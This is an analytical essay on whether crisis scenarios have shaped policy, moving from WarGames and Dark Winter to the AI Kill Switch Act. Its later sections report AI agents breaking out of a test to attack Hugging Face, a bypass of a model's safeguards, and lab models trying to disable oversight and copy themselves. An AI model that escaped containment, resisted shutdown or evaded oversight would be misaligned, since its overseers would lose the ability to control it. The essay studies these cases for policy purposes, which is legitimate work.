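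The film's main technical premise, that an outsider could get into a military computer over a telephone line, was sound. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967. The idea that a computer could start a nuclear war by itself was much more doubtful, but NSDD-145 did not depend on that idea. Before he acted, Reagan had asked whether the story was realistic, so the policy could draw on what his staff knew about real computers.

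Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted the question, since Ware's warning had drawn no similar response from a president in 16 years. The film's link to the directive is less certain. In the summer of 1983 the FBI also caught the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere, and intelligence officials had long worried about Soviet eavesdropping. The government would probably have adopted a computer security policy eventually, but the film seems to have brought it forward.

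The film had much less influence on what the policy said. NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, a leading role in protecting computers, including some civilian ones. Many members of Congress objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of the civilian work to a standards agency.

### Waiting for an electronic Pearl Harbor

By the 1990s, American officials and security experts were warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple the country. These warnings assumed far more than *WarGames* did about what a hacker could achieve. Attackers would have to break into the systems that run power, water, transport and banking, keep them out of action, and cause so much disruption that the economy or society broke down.

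Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, calls such stories cyber-doom scenarios. His *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) begins with a supporter of cyber wargames who insists that their scenes of "chaos in our streets" are realistic. Lawson compares the predicted breakdown with what happened in earlier disasters. Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011) lists blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina among his examples. All of them disabled important infrastructure, Katrina for weeks across a large area, but the country kept functioning.

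Lawson (2019) could still write in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* that no cyberattack had come close to the feared effects. Hackers had by then confirmed part of the premise by cutting off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but the power companies restored it within hours.

Lawson argues in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* that these scenarios are unrealistic and encourage bad policy. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) says doomsday language distracts from the risks organisations face every day and helps Russia, which wants Western countries to look vulnerable. Both criticisms are plausible, but it is hard to identify a defence that a government neglected because it was preparing for a digital Pearl Harbor.

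People who believe the warnings can reply that a country may have avoided disaster partly because it took them seriously. Dunn Cavelty, in *Cyber-threats*, sees a strong tendency to exaggerate, but also quotes the political scientist Barry Buzan's warning that a government too quick to raise the alarm "risks paranoia", while one that is too slow may not prepare for a major attack "until too late". Lawson's historical record is not enough to settle this, because it shows only what attackers have done so far.

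Some warnings also rested on better evidence than a story. Kaplan describes a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which NSA staff attacked the Defense Department's real networks with commonly available hacking tools and got in within four days. This was good evidence that attackers could break in, but the exercise did not test whether a break-in could bring down a society.

The evidence that cyber-doom scenarios changed policy is weak, even though they were common for more than twenty years. Officials heard them alongside reports of real intrusions, and nobody seems to have traced a specific decision to a specific scenario, as Kaplan does for *WarGames*. According to the Mercatus Center, which published Lawson's paper, some people turned to these scenarios because they were frustrated that policymakers were, in their view, ignoring the threat, and they thought fear would be more persuasive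 than argument. If policymakers were ignoring the threat, the earlier warnings had achieved little.

### From *The Cobra Event* to Dark Winter

President Bill Clinton also took an interest in a work of fiction, Richard Preston's 1997 thriller *The Cobra Event*, in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. He recommended it to colleagues and had Pentagon officials brief him on whether the plot was plausible, according to Crowley in *Political booknotes*. In an interview in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), Clinton said that Preston's sources had seemed "fairly credible".

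Bill Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 because he had read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, according to the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in *Time*. *Time* adds that critics quickly showed the novel's virus to be implausible. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to fiction. The novel probably led to the meeting, but its effect on spending is uncertain. Lakoff's *Unprepared* points out that officials also had reports of secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and that the religious group Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

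Specialists who wanted more money for biodefence still struggled to convince officials, because nobody had ever carried out a mass biological attack. In June 2001 several research organisations therefore held the Dark Winter exercise at Andrews Air Force Base. Lakoff reports that their stated aims were to raise awareness among senior security experts and to "catalyze actions" to improve prevention and response. Twelve prominent figures, including former senator Sam Nunn as the president, played senior officials in front of more than a hundred observers, some of them journalists.

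In the scenario, which begins in December 2002, attackers have released smallpox in three shopping malls. The country's 12 million doses of vaccine run out within two weeks. By then more than a thousand people have died, and cases are still rising fast. Lakoff notes that no decision by the players could have prevented disaster, which was also true of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

*Dark Winter* (2001), the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's script for the exercise, also led players towards mass vaccination. A briefing slide listed it as "preferred" if there was enough vaccine. Six days into the story, players read fictional news reports that both parties were fiercely criticising the government because it could not vaccinate the entire population. Players who left believing that the country needed more vaccine may have been right, but the script had encouraged that conclusion.

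### How many people does one smallpox patient infect?

The most disputed technical premise was the number of people each patient infects. The designers used 10, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, but a briefer told the players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

According to Lakoff, the designers chose their rate by studying 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and modelling the exercise on the one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They did not think that outbreak's rate was the most likely, but it would produce a crisis that kept getting worse. That suited a rehearsal, but people later cited the exercise as evidence of what an attack would do.

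The designers defended the rate of 10 infections per patient as conservative, according to Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, a commentary hostile to the exercise. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox and then directed the Johns Hopkins centre, liked to cite two outbreaks with higher figures. One patient appeared to have infected 17 people in Germany in 1970, and another had infected 38 in Yugoslavia.

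But those patients were unusual. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, called the number infected in the Yugoslav case "probably a record", and found that patients in most outbreaks infected fewer than two others on average. J. Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They cannot pass on the virus until they have symptoms, and by then most are too ill to leave bed. Lane also thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that hospitals would fail to isolate the sick.

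*Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* adds that the Yugoslav epidemic mainly affected Kosovan Albanians, who had relatively little access to public health services. The number of people a patient infects depends on conditions like these as well as on the virus, so the Yugoslav outbreak was a poor guide to what would happen in Oklahoma.

Raymond Gani and Steve Leach published an estimate between these extremes in *Nature* in December 2001, with each smallpox patient infecting an average of four to six people. According to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, they said that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks. But they thought estimates of around two were too low, because those estimates seemed to overlook the immunity many people had at the time. They also found that each patient could infect 10 to 12 people early in an outbreak.

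That last finding partly supports the designers. An attack would begin with doctors who had never seen smallpox, and they might take days to recognise it. The exercise went wrong by applying the high rate to several successive waves of infection. Suppose that 100 people catch smallpox in an attack and each patient infects *R* others. Without any change in *R*, the number of new cases in the third wave after the attack is

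100 × *R*³.

Starting from 100 cases, the third wave has 100,000 cases if *R* is 10 and 12,500 if *R* is 5. But if each patient infects 10 people in the first wave and only two in each of the next two, because hospitals have begun to isolate patients, the third wave has 100 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 cases. A designer who applied the correct *R* for the first fortnight to all three waves could therefore overestimate the third wave by a factor of 25.

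The rate also affects how much vaccine a country needs. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, CDC researchers assumed that an attack infected 100 people, each patient infected three others, and quarantine and vaccination began on day 30. They expected about 4,200 cases. Past outbreaks had typically required 2,155 vaccinations per case, which gives

4,200 × 2,155 ≈ 9.1 million doses.

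The 12 million doses in the American stockpile would have been enough, although the researchers' high estimate of the doses needed was more than 29 million. The vaccine ran out in Dark Winter partly because of the infection rate and partly because the designers also chose a much larger imaginary attack, with 2,000 cases before the second wave began.

Exercise designers can create a serious crisis even with a lower transmission rate. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* describes a later exercise, Atlantic Storm, in which each patient infected only three others. Its designers created a worldwide emergency by having attackers strike several major cities on the same day.

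### The vaccination programme that followed

Dark Winter's organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress. After seeing a video of the fictional outbreak, the chairman of one congressional committee said he felt he had "been in the middle of a movie". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld mentioned the exercise several times, according to Scientific American.

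In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme but acknowledged that the government had no information that an attack was imminent (Institute of Medicine, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program*, 2005). Officials planned to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteers from the health service within 30 days, and later up to 10 million health and emergency workers.

The Dark Winter exercise was probably not the main cause of the US smallpox vaccination programme. Rose interviewed nearly twenty health officials for *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (2006). A senior CDC official told him that the White House had already decided on a programme by early 2002. His interviewees consistently linked the decision to fears that Iraq had biological weapons and might use them in the coming war. Rose says Dark Winter played a smaller role by publicising weaknesses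 in public health, which set the stage for the debate.

The government also had other reasons to prepare. The exercise's script mentions a CDC contract for 40 million more doses of vaccine, so the government was enlarging its stockpile before the exercise. In October 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US mail, and the health department's biodefence spending rose from $271 million to nearly $3 billion within a year. In *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, Scahill quotes Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, who called the Dark Winter briefing dramatic but said "we were well on this road already".

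The Dark Winter exercise is difficult to separate from the fear of Iraq, though. In the script, Iraqi troops gather near the Kuwaiti border, and the player acting as CIA director receives a memo about a Russian smallpox scientist who has gone to work in Iraq. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center later used the exercise to argue that the danger from Saddam Hussein was only months away. Some officials may have found the Iraqi threat easier to imagine because they already knew the scenario.

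The disputed infection rate had little to do with the size of the programme. The CDC's vaccine advisers first proposed vaccinating staff at a small number of designated hospitals, which meant about 15,000 people. Critics objected that sick people go to whichever hospital is nearest, so every hospital would need vaccinated staff. There were about 5,100 hospitals, and each might need about 100 workers:

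5,100 × 100 = 510,000.

This premise about patients' behaviour was sensible, but the planners had less basis for assuming that half a million healthy people would agree to be vaccinated. Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease scientist, expected 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions per million vaccinations, according to the United States Embassy (2002), or 7 to 26 among 500,000 people. The risk would seem small during an epidemic, but nobody in the world had smallpox. Unions opposed the programme, the government had no effective plan to compensate people who were harmed, and reports of heart problems followed.

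By the end of 2003 about 39,000 people had received the vaccine, 8% of the target. This happens to be close to the roughly 40,000 first responders Lane had originally wanted to vaccinate. No smallpox attack has occurred, so the programme has never been tested in one.

Dark Winter probably did more to encourage further exercises. John Hamre, who directed one of the organisations behind it, told Congress that the country would need many more such exercises. As biodefence budgets grew, the CDC paid RAND to design and run public health exercises across the country. Overall, there is moderate evidence that Dark Winter made officials pay more attention to smallpox, but only weak evidence that it caused the vaccination programme.

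### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

A real pandemic later tested Britain's preparations for influenza. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, which The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* describes as a three-day simulation of an H2N2 influenza pandemic. The scenario began several weeks into the outbreak, so players had to cope with a virus that was already widespread.

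The exercise found that Britain's capacity was "currently not sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The finding was correct, but the government was slow to act on it. By June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the work was two years late in 2019, and that planning for a possible no-deal Brexit delayed it further.

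The tasks that Scotland had not completed when COVID-19 arrived included expanding social care and checking that health workers' protective equipment fitted them. These are close to no-regret measures, because they would have been useful against almost any virus, whether or not the scenario's designers had picked the right disease.

Cygnus therefore changed preparations very little. The older assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, on which the government had based its 2011 pandemic strategy, had far more influence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), by the former judge Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (quoted in The Week).

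The assumption clearly affected the government's response to COVID-19. Critics blame the government for basing its early response on the influenza plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said that she regrets this reliance and that it left the government less prepared than it should have been.

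Planners had good reason to prepare for influenza, which had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century and another in 2009. Their assumption that nobody would be able to stop a pandemic virus from spreading did more damage, because it led them to concentrate on coping with the illness and deaths. The Independent reports that they treated some level of both as "inevitable" and did not consider how to suppress the disease.

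Other countries tried to suppress COVID-19 with measures such as travel restrictions and testing. Britain gave up community testing in spring 2020, as cases were rising fast. Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad. This is a politician's judgement in hindsight, and he had been responsible for much of the planning. Still, Britain's experience shows that a government can overlook ways to suppress a virus when its plans begin after the virus has spread.

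Running a second scenario would not necessarily have solved the problem. The BBC reports that Britain held training events on coronaviruses as well as influenza in the 2010s. Officials had practised for the right kind of virus, but they did not change the national plan as a result.

### Wrong premises and narrow ones

| Scenario | Technical premise | How the premise held up | Evidence that the scenario changed policy |
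|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | An outsider can get into a military computer by telephone | Sound | Strong for the president's question, moderate for NSDD-145 |
| Electronic Pearl Harbor | A cyberattack can make society or the economy break down | Attackers can cut off services, but nothing close to a breakdown had followed by 2019 | Weak |
| *The Cobra Event* | A scientist can make and release an extraordinarily harmful virus | Implausible for the virus in the novel | Fairly strong for one White House meeting, weak for spending |
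| Dark Winter | Each patient infects 10 others, wave after wave | Possible early on, too high for most outbreaks | Moderate for attention to smallpox, weak for the vaccination programme |
| Exercise Cygnus | The next pandemic will be influenza, and nobody can stop it spreading | Influenza was a reasonable choice, but planners relied on it too heavily | Weak for the exercise, strong for the older assumption behind it |

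Governments could have caught the wrong premises by asking specialists to check them. The outbreaks suggesting that Dark Winter's infection rate was too high had happened decades earlier, and anybody could have compared the virus in *The Cobra Event* with real ones. Reagan and Clinton both asked for such a check, but a check helps only if its findings reach everyone who later cites the scenario.

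The planners needed somebody to ask which of their influenza measures would fail against a virus that spread differently, and whether they were ruling out containment too soon. Checking the influenza assumption with specialists would not have exposed the problem, because any specialist asked in 2016 would have said, correctly, that another influenza pandemic was likely.

Baroness Hallett's recommendations would make this narrowness easier to see. She wants each government in the UK to publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six, and to keep the reports in a single online archive. If one exercise after another began with a disease that nobody could contain, an outsider could notice the pattern in the archive before the next outbreak.

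## Have AI scenarios changed policy?

Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* is a useful standard for judging newer scenarios. After seeing the film, he questioned a general, and a directive on computer security followed. An official who reads an AI scenario may do nothing, or may repeat its premises to colleagues, who may then accept them. The scenario has changed policy only if a government makes a rule or spends money because of it.

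AI scenarios have reached senior American officials, but there seems to be no public record of one leading to a rule or a budget. Real events in 2026 had a clearer effect, although the best-known bill linked to the Hugging Face attack was already in draft when the attack became public.

### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

On a *New York Times* podcast in May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance how much he worried about AI (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance had not listened to an earlier episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, but said he had "actually read the paper".

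His own worries mostly differed from the paper's. He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to other people, and that bank accounts might soon become insecure. He expected jobs to change fairly slowly, and pointed out that the US has more bank tellers now than when cash machines arrived. He did not mention the scenario's much faster timetable, or an AI that hides its goals.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and dominate Americans through its AI. Executives in *AI 2027* make a similar argument against stopping. But American politicians were worried about Chinese AI long before the scenario came out, and Douthat had mentioned an arms race in his question, so Vance may not have got the idea from the paper.

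Commentators read this answer very differently. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that if the scenario was meant to make Vance take a pause seriously, it "appears to have failed completely". The blogger Zvi, in *AI #117*, was impressed that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real". One undecided answer is too little evidence for either conclusion.

Vance has remained uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he is troubled by some uses of AI and by people treating it as a person, and contrasts this unease with the administration's support for deregulation. His concerns are close to what he told Douthat about chatbots and have little to do with the plot of *AI 2027*.

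### An adviser who felt misled

Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, was annoyed when Kokotajlo's forecasts moved to later dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, describes Krishnan as feeling that somebody had sold him "a bill of goods". Marcus himself goes much further, arguing that the US built its national policy around the mistaken idea that artificial general intelligence was about to arrive, and that many of the scenario's talking points had spread to Washington.

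Marcus does not identify a decision that *AI 2027* changed. As far as he can tell, the White House takes its cues from popular podcasts, whose hosts had embraced the scenario. The scenario could plausibly have influenced officials this way, but they could also have heard such predictions directly from AI companies. Marcus says that belief in these predictions helps the companies raise money. If he is right about the scenario's influence, it may have encouraged investment and racing more than caution.

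Krishnan's complaint is better evidence of the harm a prominent date can do. An official who feels misled about 2027 may dismiss the next warning, even if it is more accurate. Krishnan was due to leave his position at the end of June 2026, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). In April, the forecasters had already begun to move their estimates back towards the original date.

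The AI Futures Project's next major publication, in July 2026, made its policy advice explicit, whereas *AI 2027* had left officials to draw their own lessons from the plot. "AI 2040: Plan A", by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, recommends that the major powers agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, with checks to confirm that everyone is complying. AI companies would publish almost everything about their work except the models' weights.

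So far there is no sign that the proposal has changed any government's plans. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo defends recommending the right policy even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". Lawfare, which interviewed him, reports that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the proposal.

### Another film at Camp David

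In 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". That October, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

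The evidence that the film influenced Biden is much weaker than the evidence that *WarGames* influenced Reagan. Reed did not describe Biden asking his staff to check the film's premise. The White House's work on AI was also well under way, since it had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023, the month the film came out. The film may have made Biden keener on an order that he would probably have signed anyway. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

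### Real models get a faster response

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in May 2026 members of the administration were considering a formal government review of new AI models. This was a change for an administration that had made a point of removing AI rules. The White House had already intervened in the release of a real model, Anthropic's Mythos, because of its abilities.

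The government had no plan ready. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so. Researchers had warned for years that AI models would affect national security, but officials, if they heard the warnings, had not turned them into a procedure.

Another real finding led to the export controls that shut down two Anthropic models in June. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, which let the model identify software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within weeks. Still, this finding is much more clearly linked to a policy decision than any scenario is.

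An association with doomsday stories can count against a policy. A plan for Trump to sign an executive order on AI fell apart hours before the signing. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", though the same source said the main reason the plan fell apart was Trump's dislike of regulation. Axios also quotes Trump on a more reassuring premise, that we "always have something to stop them". Studies of how alarming assumptions influence policy should also consider the comforting ones that officials repeat.

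### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's office named the attack and the June export controls in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and claimed that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

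However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors almost certainly did not write this text in response to the attack, though the attack gave them a good moment to introduce it. The export controls are a more likely influence, since they came a month before the draft.

In the Washington Examiner, the lawyers and technologists Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that science fiction inspired the bill (*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). The early draft is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. The bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a model that undermines its own off switch or gets unauthorised access to its own weights.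 AI agents do both in fiction, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, cites laboratory tests in which real models tried to disable oversight and copy themselves.

The bill would apply to companies that offer other people an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would need to be able to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

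The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order an AI system shut down, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only slow the system down or suspend some accounts. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could go to court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

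### Would the bill have covered the attack?

The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack happened during a test and that most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

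A lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That argument would not solve the problem of the unreleased model. Lieu's office mentioned only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that OpenAI had also named a more capable pre-release model. Read literally, the revenue test is awkward even for products on sale, because a model launched this year earned nothing last year. The bill would let the secretary change the rules on which companies and systems are covered, but it gives no similar power to remove the exception for tests.

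The bill may also not cover the export-control case, because an emergency order would require an incident to have already happened, and a researcher's discovery of a way around safeguards does not clearly qualify. The bill would give the government a general shutdown power but might not have let it act in either of the cases its sponsors cite. It also might not apply to Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain keeps that model for its own use.

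### Objections and support

Some critics worry more about how the government would use the power. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) objects that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The bill specifies who decides and lists possible actions, but it is less satisfactory on when they would be justified. An incident that causes unintended harm counts only if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but loss of control counts with no minimum level of harm. An agent that tested a website for security flaws while searching for old divorce records could qualify, although the government's response would still have to be proportionate.

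The power to give orders may also be of little use if nobody knows how to carry them out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The paper examines cutting the electricity and finds that US authorities could not legally do so fast enough.

Supporters have a good reply to the charge that the bill is based on fiction, because the government has already shut down AI models using an export law designed for something else. A dedicated law could set out the available measures, require a report to Congress and give companies a way to appeal, which would be useful whether or not an AI ever tries to take over. Moran says the aim is to keep humans able to control the technology they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes that let a car go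 faster, because customers will trust AI agents more if developers can stop them.

The bill is still a proposal. In late November it was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the House, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began in January. Lawmakers also had a rival bill to consider, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would stop states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch by mid-September. A dramatic incident therefore doesn't guarantee a law, even when it strengthens the case for an existing bill.

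### Where other rules came from

The first state laws on reporting AI incidents predate the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain them. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after an expert panel he had convened recommended more transparency from AI developers. The law requires companies to report, among other things, a loss of control that kills or injures someone. New York's legislature passed its own reporting bill in June 2025. Legislators in both states were preparing for a kind of event that crisis scenarios describe, but that is not evidence that a particular scenario persuaded them.

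The White House accord with AI companies in September 2026 and the UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework in November both came after the attack. The attack may have contributed to both, but so may the rapid improvement of AI models, and the dates are not enough to tell their effects apart.

The attack did change the discussion among specialists. At an event on failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the issues had gone from "theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". He called for mandatory incident reporting. A prediction can also get attention without a story or an accident. Semafor reports that a departing Anthropic researcher jolted some members of Congress by warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. A bipartisan group of senators was already working on an AI safety bill.

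### Companies prepare for the day after

Scenarios may have more influence on laws that nobody has passed yet. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they expect the public and politicians to then turn against the companies. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

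The planners assume that Democrats, with more power after the November elections, would quickly try to shut AI down but would struggle. Many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on spending on data centres, and anyone can already download capable models. The companies are preparing mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the policies that leaders will turn to after the first disaster.

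OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's account of the political aims relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check how much of the planning is for lobbying and how much is for responding to an emergency.

The choice of premise matters here because the companies have a commercial interest in it. If dangerous models are already freely available, shutting down a company's product seems less useful and paying for AI defences more so. The premise is partly true, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. But a disaster could equally start inside a company, as the July attack did, and legislators who had heard only about downloadable models might overlook the companies' own tests.

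Three months before the Hugging Face attack, The Progressive's opinion article *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) called for emergency legislation to be "on the shelf" before a catastrophe. Something close to this happened with the AI Kill Switch Act, although that bill has not passed. People who have a draft ready when a crisis comes can influence the law even if they did not predict the crisis correctly.

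### How much influence can be shown?

| Scenario or event | Did it reach officials? | Did officials repeat its premises? | Did it change a rule or a budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes, including Vance | Possibly, but Vance's point about China was already common | Not shown |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes, Biden watched it | Not shown | Not shown |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
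| Companies' "day after" exercises | The companies are lobbying Congress | Not shown | Not yet |
| Discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Yes | Officials treated the model as a security risk | Yes, temporary export controls |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, in arguments for the AI Kill Switch Act | Not shown; the bill has not passed |

The public record probably understates the influence of scenarios. A politician who wants support for a bill has good reason to cite a real attack rather than a scenario, even if the scenario first made the danger seem real. Officials also attend exercises in private, and an idea from one of them could reach a bill through several briefings without anyone remembering its source.

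That possibility does not justify Marcus's claim that a whole national policy grew out of such ideas. The evidence supports only the view that scenarios have made some officials aware of AI risks and may have supplied ideas for laws. Officials' actions in 2026 are easier to trace to the abilities and behaviour of real models.

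## Which preparations does each assumption favour?

In 2026 American officials acted much more readily on what real models did than on stories. They still have to choose how to prepare for emergencies that have not happened, and that choice depends on assumptions they may never have discussed. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that policymakers often have an unstated view of what kind of technology AI is, and that this view shapes how they handle its risks. An official who thinks AI is mostly hype will consider warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks overrated. One who sees AI as a normal technology may expect defensive tools to spread in time to keep the danger manageable. Neither is likely to fund a shutdown system, but changing their minds would take different evidence for each.

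### Testing a policy against an extreme story

Critics of extreme scenarios worry that vivid plots will bring bad assumptions into policy, but the AI Futures Project thinks a detailed plot can also expose such assumptions. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether governments and companies are still acting in their own interests. A writer who cannot produce such a story has probably found a weakness in the proposal.

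The group's best example comes from its own drafts of what became "AI 2040: Plan A", which *Introducing Plan A* presents as a wish list rather than a prediction. The group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform human programmers. It then realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group might have missed this gap if it had argued for a treaty in the abstract. It added a crash programme at an earlier point in the story to develop the technology, and changed its real policy priorities too.

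The group also applies the method to liability law, which would make AI companies pay for harm their models cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between keeping Agent-4, which may be working against the company, and losing its lead over a Chinese rival. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. But this objection applies only to that scenario, and the group accepts that liability looks better if the main danger is people misusing AI, because the authorities who enforce the law would survive the crisis.

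Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in AI copyright cases, doubts that such stories help at all. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they do not point to realistic policy changes. He grants that AI agents could plausibly break out of their containers. His complaint fits many newspaper scenarios, but the missing verification technology is a counterexample, because writing that story led to a specific research programme.

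A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that every concrete scenario assumes somebody has the authority to pause a company or enforce an agreement, and the plot can hide the fact that nobody does. The group's test of incentives does not catch this, because an official can want to act but lack the legal power. The White House was in roughly that position in May 2026, when it wanted a say over new models. Writers who use a scenario to test a policy should therefore name the law that authorises each order in the story.

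### What the word "rogue" suggests

News reports said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone rogue. Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the word "rogue" in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). He argues that it suggests the agents were beyond their makers' control and the companies could have done little. In his view, developers who give software a goal without specifying limits should expect it to try every available route. Computer scientists have understood this problem for decades, and Desai names it after *WarGames*, the film that worried Reagan.

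The wording of a scenario affects what a government prepares. If the agents rebelled, emergency powers to fight an AI seem urgent. If a company ran a careless test, the better response is to regulate tests and hold companies responsible for them.

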